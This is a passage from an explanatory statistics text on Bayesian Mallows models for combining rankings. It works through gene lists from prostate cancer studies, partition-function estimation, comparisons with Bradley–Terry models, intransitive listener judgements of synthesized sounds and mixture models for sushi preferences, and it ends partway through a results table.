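Every simulated assessor ranked all ten items, and average ranks work best with such complete rankings. The people in the beach experiment gave no ranks to average. One could score each beach by the share of its comparisons it won, but a beach would score too high if it happened to be compared with unpopular ones. The Mallows sampler accounts for this through the latent rankings, and it also gives an interval for each beach, which the Borda count alone does not. The simulation tested neither advantage.

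## Merging five short lists when agreement is weak

The beach experiment had sixty assessors and fifteen items, while a case from cancer research had only five assessors and 89 items. Five studies had compared gene activity in prostate cancer patients and healthy people, and each ranked genes by how strongly their activity differed between the two groups. Vitelli and colleagues treated each study as an assessor, took its top 25 genes and looked for a consensus ranking. Each study's ranking reflects its patients, its laboratory methods and chance rather than human preferences, but the case shows what the method does with few assessors and many items.

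The five lists overlap little. They have 125 places but contain 89 different genes, so at least 53 genes appear in only one list. Each list still orders 1,900 of the 3,916 pairs of genes, made up of 300 pairs within the list and 1,600 pairs in which only one gene made the list. That is 49% of all pairs, about the same share as the average person's answers ordered in the beach experiment. But on average only 2.4 studies order a given pair of genes, compared with 28 people for a pair of beaches.

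### Completing a top-25 list

The sampler updates the consensus and α as it did for the beaches, but it fills in latent rankings differently. A study's 25 observed ranks never change, and its other 64 genes occupy ranks 26 to 89 in an unknown order. In each round the sampler shuffles those 64 genes at random, then accepts or rejects the new latent ranking by the same rule as before, based on the change in distance to the current consensus.

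Suppose there are five genes, the current consensus is ABCDE and α is 2. A study listed only its top two genes, B then D, and its current latent ranking is BDACE, which has a footrule distance of 6 from the consensus. Shuffling the last three genes gives BDECA, which increases the distance by 4 to 10, so the computer accepts the shuffle with probability exp(−(2/5) · 4), or about 0.20. B and D always keep ranks 1 and 2. If they were instead an arbitrary subset that the study had ordered, only their relative order would be fixed, and both could change rank.

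Liu and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer, ranking twenty potatoes by weight. They cut each person's ranking down to its top few potatoes, seven on average. In all ten data sets they made this way, the Mallows consensus was closer to the true order by weight than the Plackett–Luce consensus was.

### Estimating the partition function

Updating α requires the partition function Z. The exact counts used for the beaches stop at 50 items, and at 14 for Spearman's distance, so with 89 genes the computer has to estimate Z. Vitelli and colleagues do this by importance sampling, which estimates a huge sum from a random sample of its terms. The computer draws K rankings r₁, …, r_K from a distribution q that is easy to sample, and calculates

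Ẑ(α) = (1/K) · Σ_k exp(−(α/n) · d(r_k, e)) / q(r_k)

where e is the ranking 1, 2, …, n. Dividing by q corrects for how often each ranking turns up. In the earlier example with three items, the six terms add up to 2.625. If q gives every ranking probability 1/6, each draw contributes six times its term, and the average over many draws approaches 2.625.

A uniform q works badly when there are many items, because it almost never produces the rankings near e that contribute most to the sum. Vitelli and colleagues instead chose a q that resembles the Mallows distribution. The computer takes the items in random order and draws an unused rank for each, favouring ranks close to the item's rank in e. Each draw is from at most n ranks, and q(r_k) is the product of the probabilities of the ranks drawn.

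The researchers had no exact Z to compare with beyond 50 items, so they checked whether the estimate settles as K grows. The table shows the largest relative change in the estimate, over all values of α, compared with using a tenth as many samples.

| Samples K | 75 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.921 | 1.709 |
| 10,000 | 0.373 | 0.355 |
| 100,000 | 0.084 | 0.187 |
| 1 million | 0.056 | 0.045 |
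| 10 million | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 100 million | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The gene analysis used ten million samples to estimate Z. The posterior contains Z to the power N, where N is the number of assessors, so having more assessors magnifies any error in Z. A 1% error becomes about 5% with five studies and a factor of 2.7 with a hundred. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, K, so K has to grow faster than N² to offset the magnification.

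These errors affect α more than the consensus. The joint posterior splits into two factors:

P(α, ρ | data) = P(α | data) · P(ρ | α, data)

Z cancels from the posterior for ρ at any fixed α, so it appears only in P(α | data). A wrong Z therefore gives some values of α the wrong weight but doesn't change the distribution of ρ at each α. The overall posterior for ρ is a weighted average of those distributions, so it changes little if they are similar across the plausible values of α. In simulations with up to 100 items and 1,000 assessors, approximating Z with as few as 10,000 samples had no visible effect on the consensus. A cruder formula for Z, designed for very large n, slightly distorted the posterior for α but not the consensus.

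Part of this argument relies on a large N to confine α to a narrow range, and five studies are too few to do that. But Z is easiest to estimate when agreement is weak. At α = 0, q is exactly uniform and a single sample gives the correct value of Z, which is n!.

### Genes that no study listed

The largest of the five studies covered 7,567 genes, but the analysis includes only the 89 that at least one study listed. Vitelli and colleagues proved that leaving out the rest does not change the order of the 89 in the MAP ranking, for any of the three distances. An unlisted gene shares the leftover ranks in every study, while a listed gene shares them only in the studies that left it out and has a better rank in at least one other. If a consensus ranking places an unlisted gene above a listed one, swapping the two therefore cannot lower the ranking's posterior probability, so the MAP ranking has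 all the listed genes on top.

Adding a gene that no study named can change the posterior probabilities, even if A still ranks ahead of B in the most probable consensus. In a small example using the Kendall distance, two studies name only A as their top gene and a third names only B. If each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, and A and B are the only genes, the posterior probability of AB is 0.67. After adding a gene C that nobody named, with the same penalty per reversed pair, the most probable consensus is ABC, but its probability is only 0.43. ACB and BAC have 0.22 each. The probability that A comes first falls only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65.

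The data give no information about the relative order of items that nobody listed, so the posterior remains uncertain about it. In one of the shortened potato data sets, nobody listed the six lightest potatoes, and Liu and colleagues found that the posterior spread evenly over their ranks.

### The consensus of the five studies

Vitelli and colleagues ran twenty random walks, with ten million rounds in total, in 16 minutes. A gene could move up to 40 places in the consensus in one step, whereas the limit was two places when ranking beaches. Steps that long are practical only if most moves barely change the posterior probability.

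The posterior mean of α was 0.56, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.29. By a normal approximation, a study's full ranking at α = 0.56 is on average only about 8% closer to the consensus than a random shuffle. The prior did not cause this low value, since its mean was 20 and it was almost flat over the interval. Vitelli and colleagues take the estimate as a sign of low agreement between the studies, but add that having more items than assessors and only partial lists also helps keep α small.

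The top of the ranking is much clearer than one would expect from this value. Each of the top ten genes in the MAP ranking has a probability of at least 0.56 of being in the consensus top ten, while no other gene exceeds 0.15. Without any data, every gene would have a probability of 0.11. A few genes seem to stand out even though the studies agree on little else. But these probabilities assume that only 89 genes exist, and they would be smaller if the analysis included the thousands that no study listed.

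The genes HPN and AMACR come first and second in the MAP ranking, in three earlier analyses of the same data, and in all six lists that Vitelli and colleagues produced with two other software packages. Third place goes to FASN, GDF15 or NME2, depending on the method. The lists differ less in which genes are in the top ten than in the order of those genes. Nine of the genes in the Bayesian top ten also appear in the top ten of every other list except the one based on median ranks, which shares seven.

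The researchers compared the methods by measuring the footrule distance from each consensus to the five lists, giving every gene outside a top 25 the rank 57.5, the average of the leftover ranks. The printed formula adds up the distances over all genes, but the reported values are too small for such a sum and must be averages per gene. The MAP ranking had the smallest distance, 12.56. The two lists from the package RankAggreg scored 12.67 and 12.98, although the package gave a different list on each run. The four simpler averages scored between 13.04 and 15.26. These results are weak evidence for the Bayesian method, because a model that uses the footrule should do well on a footrule test, its lead over the best competitor is below 1%, and closeness to the lists does not show that a ranking is correct.

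### Mallows or Bradley–Terry for very sparse data

Researchers disagree about which model is safer when judgements are very scarce. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) favour the Mallows model in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data*. They compare it with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model that Crispino had also helped to develop, in which each assessor has personal scores that scatter around shared ones. They report that the Bradley–Terry model performed poorly against the Bayesian Mallows model when each person made only a limited number of comparisons and never repeated one.

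They attribute this largely to the strong-connection condition. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that some assessor preferred to an item in the other group. The three answers about A, B and C had no best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores because they failed this condition. Adding a prior makes it possible to estimate scores. One common prior has the same effect as giving each item one win and one loss against an imaginary average item, as Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) explain in *Learning when to rank*. But with few real comparisons, the scores depend heavily on the prior, and Crispino and colleagues say analysts would have to test how much.

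Liu and colleagues measured the difference with the potatoes by giving the models between 10% and 100% of each person's 190 pairwise comparisons. Below about 30%, the ordinary Bradley–Terry consensus was considerably less accurate than the Mallows one, and above that the two were similar. They also compared the Mallows model with hierarchical Bradley–Terry at predicting each person's own top three. With 10% of the pairs, the Mallows model got 2.5 of the three right on average and hierarchical Bradley–Terry got about 1.7. Hierarchical Bradley–Terry needed roughly half of all pairs to reach 2.5. The test suited the Mallows model because the researchers derived every comparison from a complete ranking, so nobody contradicted themselves. The twelve assessors also largely agreed with one another.

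In *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, Hao and Austerweil (2025) chose Bradley–Terry for a problem with far fewer assessors. They wanted to know the order in which biomarkers, such as protein levels and memory scores, become abnormal in people with several brain diseases at once. Data on such patients are scarce, so they combined two to four partial rankings, each the known order for one disease. In preliminary experiments, they ran BayesMallows repeatedly on the same lists and got very different central rankings. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was about 0.1 across runs, which is what ten random rankings would score on average. Bradley–Terry scored above 0.9. Hao and Austerweil therefore used the Bradley–Terry order as the centre of their own Mallows model and set its agreement parameter by hand.

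Reducing a flat posterior to a single ranking could explain this contrast, though this is an inference from how the models work and neither group tested it. For the lists ABC and CBA, all six consensus rankings have a total Kendall distance of 3 from the lists, so all six are equally probable. A sampler that reports its most-visited ranking will therefore give different rankings from run to run. The Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C equal scores, and a program that sorts equal scores will usually return the same order every time. The Mallows result would have a low W and the Bradley–Terry result a high one, even though the data contain no information about the order.

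Real lists seldom cancel out exactly, but something similar can happen with more items. The 18 biomarkers in Hao and Austerweil's simulations have 6.4 × 10¹⁵ possible orders. If the posterior is nearly flat, a sampler may rarely visit the same ranking twice, so the most frequent ranking is close to a random draw.

Hao and Austerweil's illustration also breaks the strong-connection condition. In one disease the order is amyloid, tau, cognitive decline, shrinkage of the hippocampus. In the other it is white matter lesions, shrinkage of the hippocampus, cognitive decline. Amyloid and white matter lesions never follow anything, so raising their scores always improves the fit. No list compares the two, and which one comes first may depend on where the software stops, which is probably the same place on every run.

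A stable order can also be wrong. Hao and Austerweil simulated patients with a known order of biomarkers and used each model as a prior for recovering that order. When the true order came from their Mallows model, the Bradley–Terry prior left 23% of pairs in the wrong order and the Mallows prior 19%. When the true order came from Bradley–Terry, the Bradley–Terry prior left 15% in the wrong order and the Mallows prior about 19%.

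The low W could instead be due to random walks that were too short. Comparing the probabilities for single items across runs would distinguish the two explanations. If every run gives amyloid a probability of, say, 0.3 of coming first, the sampler works and a single ranking is a poor summary of its output. If the probabilities differ widely between runs, the walks have not converged.

### Reporting ties and unordered pairs

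Some recent methods leave items unordered when the data do not separate them. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley infer rankings with ties, in which items of the same rank share one Bradley–Terry score. The number of ranks does not have to be set in advance. The prior gives equal probability to every number of ranks from one to the number of items and then, for a given number of ranks, to every way of dividing the items into groups of different sizes. A fast algorithm merges groups step by step in search of the most probable ranking. With sparse data, the result often has far fewer ranks than items. The method found a small group of elite universities that could not be separated using data on hiring among American computer science departments. It returns only a single best ranking, so it does not show how certain the groups are.

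In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) replace the consensus ranking with a partial order, which leaves some pairs unordered. Each item has several hidden scores, and one item precedes another only if it is ahead on all of them. With one score per item, the model reduces to Plackett–Luce. In the model's simplest form, each observed list is equally likely to be any full order consistent with the partial order. For example, if A precedes both B and C, and B and C are unordered, ABC and ACB are equally likely. Computing the likelihood requires counting these orders, which is feasible for lists of up to about 40 items. For longer lists, the researchers use a version that picks one item at a time.

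Partial orders can express relationships that ties cannot. For example, the two disease lists put amyloid before tau but do not compare white matter lesions with either. A partial order can leave the lesions unordered relative to both, whereas in a ranking with ties, lesions tied with amyloid must precede tau, and lesions tied with tau must follow amyloid.

An unordered pair also means something different from a tie. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley's ties reflect a lack of evidence, so more data can break them. Li and colleagues allow for assessors who consider two items incomparable, in which case more data would confirm that the pair has no order. They add that a partial order may describe the data better even when a complete order exists, because it is simpler. A missing order in their results therefore does not prove that people find the items incomparable.

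## Modelling listeners who contradict themselves

In the beach experiment, nine of sixty people gave circular answers, and the researchers could remove these without losing much. In an experiment on electronic music, Crispino and colleagues played pairs of synthesized sounds to 46 listeners, and 37 gave answers that no single ranking can match. Removing contradictory answers would have affected most of the participants, so the researchers extended the Mallows model to keep these answers and treat some of them as mistakes.

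The sounds came from a motion-tracking recording of a cellist drawing a bow across the strings. A computer converted the movement into sound that changed in position, volume and pitch, so listeners heard the path of the movement and not the cello. One version, S1, kept every feature of the movement, and eleven others removed or weakened some of them. Each listener heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs, in random order, and said which sound better evoked human movement of any kind. Nobody told them about the cellist. They had to choose every time and could not check or change earlier answers.

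Thirty random pairs of twelve sounds include, on average, about 20 triples in which the listener compared every pair. A listener who had a fixed ranking but reversed one answer in ten would make about 1.8 of these triples circular on average, and one who answered at random would make about 4.9. The high share of listeners who contradicted themselves is therefore compatible with a modest rate of mistakes.

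### Why circular answers break the model

No ranking is compatible with the answers A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. The posterior multiplies the listeners' terms, so a single listener who gives these answers makes it zero for every possible consensus. The sampler cannot start, because it needs an initial ranking that fits the answers. The transitive closure also fails, because the first two answers imply A ≻ C, which contradicts the third.

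Deleting any one of the three answers would restore consistency, but nothing the listener said shows which one to delete. Crispino and colleagues instead added a layer to the model. Each listener still has a latent ranking, drawn from a Mallows distribution around the consensus. When asked about a pair, the listener consults that ranking but sometimes reports the pair the wrong way round. In the simpler version, this happens with the same probability θ for every pair and every listener. If a listener gave M answers and m of them contradict a ranking R, the probability of the answers given R is

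P(answers | R, θ) = θ^m · (1 − θ)^(M − m)

The likelihood then sums over all n! rankings, each weighted by its Mallows probability:

P(answers | ρ, α, θ) = Σ over all R of P(R | ρ, α) · θ^m · (1 − θ)^(M − m)

At θ = 0, only rankings with no contradicted answers contribute, which gives the earlier model back.

Each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB contradicts one of the three circular answers, and each of the other three rankings contradicts two. With θ = 0.1, the answers have probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 under each of the first three rankings and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under each of the others. The answers alone do not favour any one of ABC, BCA and CAB, but the consensus, which draws on other listeners' answers, can. Suppose the consensus is ABC and each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, as in the earlier example with three items. The listener's latent ranking is then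 ABC with probability 0.62, and BCA and CAB with probability 0.15 each, so C ≻ A is the most likely mistake.

### Constant and distance-dependent errors

The model requires the error rate θ to be below 0.5, because otherwise it would have two mirror-image solutions. An answer that contradicts a ranking agrees with its reversal, so a ranking with an error rate of 10% gives the answers the same probability as the reversed ranking with an error rate of 90%. The rest of the model could not distinguish the two solutions, because reversing the consensus and all the latent rankings together leaves the distances between them unchanged. At exactly 0.5, the answers would carry no information about the rankings.

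A constant error rate makes a listener as likely to confuse their favourite sound with their least favourite as to confuse two neighbours. The alternative model lets the error rate fall as the items lie further apart in the listener's latent ranking:

P(mistake) = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁ · (d − 1)/(n − 2)))

Here d is the difference between the two ranks, and β₀ and β₁ are positive. For neighbours, d = 1 and the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(β₀)), which is below 0.5. With twelve sounds, β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 3, listeners would reverse neighbours 27% of the time, sounds six places apart 8% of the time, and the first and last sounds 2% of the time. Setting β₁ to 0 would make the error rate constant again.

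Crispino and colleagues also simulated data from this second model. Their estimates of β₁ were concentrated around 0, and the results closely resembled those of the constant-error model. The paper's main text does not give the value of β₁ used to simulate the answers, so the effect may have been weak or the method may have missed it. Crispino and colleagues analysed the real listeners' answers with the constant-error model only.

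### Sampling when any ranking is possible

The sampler updates α as before. The new parameter θ is easier to update, because once every listener has a latent ranking, the sampler can count the answers that contradict those rankings. The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so the sampler can draw a new θ directly, without an accept-or-reject step, from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number of contradictory answers) and 1 + (number of other answers), cut off at 0.5. If 138 of the 1,380 answers contradicted the current rankings, for example, the new θ would nearly always lie between 0.08 and 0.12. The count changes from round to round as the latent rankings change, so the draws of θ also reflect the uncertainty about which answers were mistakes.

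For the consensus and the latent rankings, the researchers replaced leap-and-shift with a swap proposal. The computer draws a whole number l between 1 and a chosen maximum, picks at random two items that are l places apart, and exchanges them. Nothing else moves. The same draw would undo the swap, so the acceptance rule needs no correction for unequal proposal probabilities. A latent ranking no longer has to stay within limits set by the person's answers, since every ranking is now possible. The computer accepts a change from R to R′ with probability

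min{ 1, exp(−(α/n) · [d(R′, ρ) − d(R, ρ)]) · (θ/(1 − θ))^(m′ − m) }

where m′ is the number of answers that contradict R′. With θ = 0.1, each additional contradicted answer divides the probability by nine.

Crispino and colleagues illustrate the step with five items. With the items relabelled so that the current latent ranking is ABCDE, the listener has preferred A to each of the other four and has also answered D ≻ E, E ≻ C and C ≻ D. These last three answers form a cycle, but only E ≻ C contradicts the current ranking.

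- Swapping B and C gives ACBDE. The listener never compared B with C, so the number of contradicted answers stays at one and only the distance to the consensus matters. If the consensus is ACBDE, the distance falls and the computer accepts the swap for certain.
- Swapping A and B gives BACDE, which also contradicts A ≻ B. With the same consensus, the footrule distance rises from 2 to 4. With α = 2, that alone would give an acceptance probability of 0.45. The additional mistake reduces it to 0.05.

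The sampler can also move to a ranking that contradicts a different answer in the circle, such as ABECD, which contradicts only D ≻ E. One way to get there from ABCDE is to swap D with E and then C with E, but the ranking in between, ABCED, contradicts two answers, so the sampler will rarely accept the first swap when θ is small.

### Tests on simulated listeners

The researchers tested the method on data simulated from the constant-error model. In the standard case, 40 people each judged about 25 of the 45 possible pairs of ten items, with θ = 0.1 and α = 3. The estimated consensus moved closer to the true one with more people, fewer mistakes, stronger agreement or more pairs per person. It was already fairly accurate when each person judged a third of the pairs.

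They also checked each person's latent ranking. They took the three items most likely to form the person's top three and counted a success if all three were in the person's true top five. Random guessing would succeed 8% of the time with ten items, 2% with fifteen and 0.4% with 25.

| Items | What varied | Values | People recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Number of people | 20, 30, 60, 120 | 88%, 83%, 83%, 75% |
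| 10 | Error rate θ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 92.5%, 87.5%, 75%, 72.5% |
| 10 | Agreement α | 2, 4, 6 | 82.5%, 95%, 92.5% |
| 10 | Pairs per person | 15, 25, 35 | 85%, 97.5%, 100% |
| 15 | Number of people | 50, 100, 150 | 65%, 58%, 60% |
| 25 | Number of people | 100, 150, 300 | 44%, 46%, 45% |

Adding people did not help to recover individual rankings. This makes sense, because other people's answers improve the consensus but reveal little about where one person departs from it. Collecting more answers from that person helps more to recover their ranking.

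Small differences in the table mean little. The standard case appears twice, once with θ = 0.1 and once with 25 pairs per person. Although the settings were identical, the test succeeded for 35 of 40 people (87.5%) in one case and 39 of 40 (97.5%) in the other. The drop from 88% to 75% as the number of people grew could also be chance. The researchers don't report how often the consensus top three would have passed the same test, so the table doesn't show how much the individual rankings add.

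### Three groups of listeners

Listeners ranged from musicologists to students with no special training, and the researchers expected them to disagree about what sounds human. They therefore used the model to divide the listeners into groups, each with its own consensus and its own α. They tried one to seven groups and chose three, because the fit improved more slowly beyond that point and the sample was small. However, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) write in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* that looking for such a slowdown often gives inconclusive results, and they propose a model that infers the number of groups instead.

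The table gives each sound's rank in the three groups, where 1 is the most human.

| Sound | Change from S1 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | None | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| S2 | Movement only in front of the listener | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| S3 | One loudspeaker | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| S4 | Spatial variation partly flattened | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| S5 | Spatial variation fully flattened | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| S6 | No volume variation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
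| S7 | No pitch variation | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| S8 | No pitch or volume variation | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| S9 | As S4, with no pitch or volume variation | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| S10 | As S5, with no pitch or volume variation | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| S11 | 30% slower | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| S12 | 50% slower | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Group 3 contains an estimated 37% of the listeners, with α = 5.32. They wanted rich movement in space, supported by changes in pitch and volume, and ranked the full version first. Group 2, with 33% and α = 5.16, also wanted pitch and volume to vary but preferred slow or limited movement. Group 1, with 31% and α = 2.66, seems to have found variation in pitch and volume distracting, since three of its top four sounds vary in neither.

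Crispino and colleagues add that spatial detail mattered to group 1, because S8, which keeps all of it, ranked first and S3, which has none, ranked eleventh. The rest of the ranking gives this little support, since S10 and S5 ranked second and third with their spatial variation fully flattened. In discussing group 1, the researchers describe S5 as lacking pitch and volume variation, but it keeps both according to their list of sounds and their account of group 2.

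The group sizes are nearly equal partly because the prior has about the same effect as adding 20 imaginary listeners to each group, or 60 in total, compared with 46 real ones. Judging from the estimates, each group probably had between 13 and 19 members. Agreement in group 1 was about as loose as among the people who ranked beaches. Swapping two neighbouring sounds multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.64 in group 1, compared with about 0.42 in the other two groups. The 95% interval for group 1's α runs from 1.14 to 4.96. Listener 30, a member of group 1, almost certainly had S3 and S6 among their top four, although neither is in the group's top four.

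The rankings of groups 1 and 3 are close to opposites. Their footrule distance is 68, while the largest possible distance is 72 and two random rankings would average 48. A single consensus ranking would have described neither group. The near-reversal may also have a more mundane explanation, which the researchers do not discuss. Some people in group 1 may have answered the question the wrong way round. The model could not detect this because, with θ below 0.5, it would infer a reversed latent ranking with few mistakes for such a listener.

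Two questionnaires, whose scores the model did not use, provide some evidence that the latent rankings reflect real differences between listeners. Listeners who scored high on awareness of spatial sound were more likely to have S1 and S7 in their top four, and those who scored high on musical sophistication were more likely to have S8 and S10 in their bottom four. Crispino and colleagues suggest that training improves spatial listening, but they did not train any listeners, and people who already listen for spatial sound may seek out music that uses it.

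### Is there a ranking behind the contradictions?

The model assumes that every listener has a complete ranking of the twelve sounds and that contradictions come from misreporting it. Crispino and colleagues mention lapses of attention, wrong entries on the answer chart, and difficulty remembering how one ordered earlier sounds. They also write that people become aware of their ranking only gradually, as more pairs come up. This is hard to distinguish from starting with no ranking and forming one during the task, which seems quite possible with abstract sounds people have never heard before. Early answers should then be less reliable than late ones, but the model doesn't use the order of the answers. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) describes a model of risky choices in which true preferences form and drift over time, and answers also contain random errors.

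A person can also give circular answers without making any mistake. Suppose a listener compares sounds by speed of movement, but compares sounds of similar speed by how much their pitch varies. Sound A is slightly faster than B, and B is slightly faster than C, but pitch varies most in C and least in A. The listener chooses B over A and C over B because of pitch, but chooses A over C because the difference in speed between them is large enough to notice. A listener who follows this rule, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder, has no underlying ranking of the three sounds.

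People may also have several rankings. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Her choices are consistent on any given day, but over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. A listener whose attention shifted from movement to pitch during the session could make circular choices in the same way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to the contradictory choices of AI language models, treating each model as a collection of consistent perspectives instead of one ranking with noise.

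The sound experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no listener judged the same pair twice. Counting circles doesn't help much either. Regenwetter and colleagues show that reversing a single preference in an otherwise perfect ranking can create one circle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two items are. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, objects to estimating error rates from whatever a theory fails to explain, and θ is an estimate of this kind. If a listener's preferences really are circular, the model still counts at least one answer in each circle as a mistake, which raises θ.

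Repeated questions provide a separate estimate of the error rate. If a person's true preference stays the same within a short session and each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Reversals in 18% of repeated questions therefore imply an error rate of 10%. At that rate, someone with the latent ranking ABC would give the circle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A on a second hearing with probability 0.08, while someone whose preferences truly formed that circle would give it with probability 0.73.

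Telling intransitive preferences apart from noisy answers or changing preferences takes many answers from each person. Birnbaum asked 22 people to choose between gambles, presenting each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed. The gambles were a hard test of transitivity because earlier researchers had designed them to produce circular preferences. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) reanalysed another team's gambling experiment, in which 30 people judged each of ten pairs 20 times. Eight people best fitted a fixed ranking with noisy answers, six fitted shifting rankings, and seven fitted models that allow intransitive preferences. The other nine could not be classified even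 with 200 answers each. Asking about every pair of sounds 20 times would require 1,320 answers from each listener, instead of 30.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret repeated choices. Regenwetter and colleagues considered a second adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these figures, because anyone who switches between rankings and matches the first two percentages must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Birnbaum points out that a person with the fixed ranking ABC would produce the same figures by making errors on 10%, 10% and 30% of these choices. He also gives an example in which two thirds of a person's true preference patterns are circular, yet the choice percentages pass the test for transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many earlier studies were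 consistent with transitive preferences, but Birnbaum's argument implies that choice percentages alone cannot establish that the preferences were transitive.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* may be a closer comparison to sounds than studies of gambles alone, because its participants chose repeatedly between works of art and between brands as well as between gambles. Most people's choices varied from one repetition to the next but were consistent with a probabilistic form of transitivity. This makes a latent ranking with noise plausible for aesthetic judgements, though the participants could recognize the things they were choosing between.

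The 46 listeners' answers show that not everyone reported a fixed ranking without error. The error rate, θ, would help to judge the remaining explanations, but Crispino and colleagues do not report it for the sound data. A value near 0.1 would fit occasional slips. Regenwetter and colleagues call a theory unsatisfying if it requires error rates approaching 50%, and they regard rates above 25% as rather large. The BayesMallows package now includes both the listeners' answers and the constant-error model, so anyone can estimate θ. One could also hide some of each listener's answers and check whether a single noisy ranking predicts the hidden answers better than several rankings or a rule that allows circular preferences. Crispino and colleagues report predictions of unseen pairs only for simulated people, who were given latent rankings.

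Whether a listener has a stable ranking matters most for statements about individuals. If they have none, a probability that S1 is in their top four describes a tendency in their answers and could change by the next day. A group's consensus is less affected, since mistakes and passing moods partly average out over many listeners, but averaging does not remove circular preferences that many of them share. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that forcing truly intransitive preferences onto a single scale biases the ranking, and its model estimates the circular part separately.

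## Finding several consensus rankings among sushi eaters and film raters

The 46 listeners in the sound experiment fell into three groups, each with its own consensus ranking. Thousands of people choosing food or films are likely to fall into groups with different tastes too. A single Mallows consensus fitted to all of them can look very certain even when it describes almost nobody's preferences.

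Suppose that 60 people hold the ranking ABC and 40 hold its reverse, CBA. ABC has the smallest total Kendall distance to the 100 rankings, so it is the MAP consensus, with a posterior probability of about 0.98. Because so many people are far from ABC, the fitted α is low, and each reversed pair makes a ranking only 28% less likely. The model then predicts that 64% of people hold one of the other four rankings, although nobody does. Asking more people would only concentrate the posterior further on ABC.

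*Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) distinguishes two reasons why rankings differ. People may give noisy reports of one correct ranking, as when they judged potatoes by weight, or they may have different preferences. A mixture model addresses the second case.

### A mixture of Mallows models

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of C groups. Group c has a share τ_c of the people, its own consensus ranking ρ_c and its own agreement parameter α_c. Each person belongs to one group, but the data do not say which. The probability that a random person holds the ranking R is therefore a weighted average over the groups:

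P(R) = Σ_c τ_c · exp(−(α_c/n) · d(R, ρ_c)) / Z(α_c)

Vitelli and colleagues sample the groups along with everything else. The computer starts with random memberships and repeats these steps:

1. It counts the members of each group and draws new shares at random, close to the proportions in those counts. As in the sound experiment, the prior acts like imaginary members of every group and pulls the shares towards equality.
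2. It updates each group's consensus and α with the same moves as for a single consensus, but adds up distances over the group's current members only.
3. It draws a new group for each person. The probability of group c is proportional to τ_c · exp(−(α_c/n) · d(R_j, ρ_c)) / Z(α_c), so people tend to join large groups whose consensus is close to their own ranking.
4. If people gave only partial answers, it also updates their latent rankings, using the consensus and α of each person's current group.

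For example, group 1 has the consensus ABC and a share of 0.6, while group 2 has CBA and a share of 0.4. In both groups, each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. Someone with the ranking BAC is one reversed pair from ABC and two from CBA. The weight is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 for group 1 and 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 for group 2, so this person joins group 1 with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Z cancels in this example only because the groups have the same α. If agreement in group 2 were so weak that each reversed pair reduced a ranking's probability by a tenth, the probability of group 1 would fall to 0.64. A group with weak agreement gives more probability to rankings far from its consensus, so people who fit the other groups badly tend to be assigned to it.

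The group numbers are arbitrary, so swapping groups 1 and 2 throughout leaves the posterior probability unchanged, and six groups can be numbered in 720 equivalent ways. During a long run, the sampler may drift from one numbering to another, which statisticians call label switching. Averaging the samples for "group 1" would then mix two different groups. Vitelli and colleagues let the sampler switch freely and renumber the groups consistently after the run. Predictions about individuals don't require this renumbering, because they depend on which consensus a person is close to, whatever its number.

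Vitelli and colleagues have to set the number of groups, C, before each run of the sampler. They try several values and, for each one, add up the distances between each person's ranking and the consensus of that person's group. This total tends to fall as C grows, because with more consensus rankings, each person can usually be matched to a closer one. They look for a bend, or elbow, after which adding groups lowers the total only slightly.

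When people have made only a few comparisons, most of each latent ranking comes from the model, so these distances are less reliable. For such data, the researchers also count how many of each person's stated or implied preferences the group's consensus contradicts.

### Six groups of sushi eaters

In a Japanese survey, 5,000 people each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. Vitelli and colleagues expected regional food cultures to produce different tastes. They fitted models with one to ten groups using the footrule distance, with a million iterations for each number of groups. The runs took one to eleven hours. Beyond six groups, adding more improved the fit less.

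The table gives each group's estimated share and α, followed by the rank of each kind of sushi in its consensus.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 24% | 13% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 28% |
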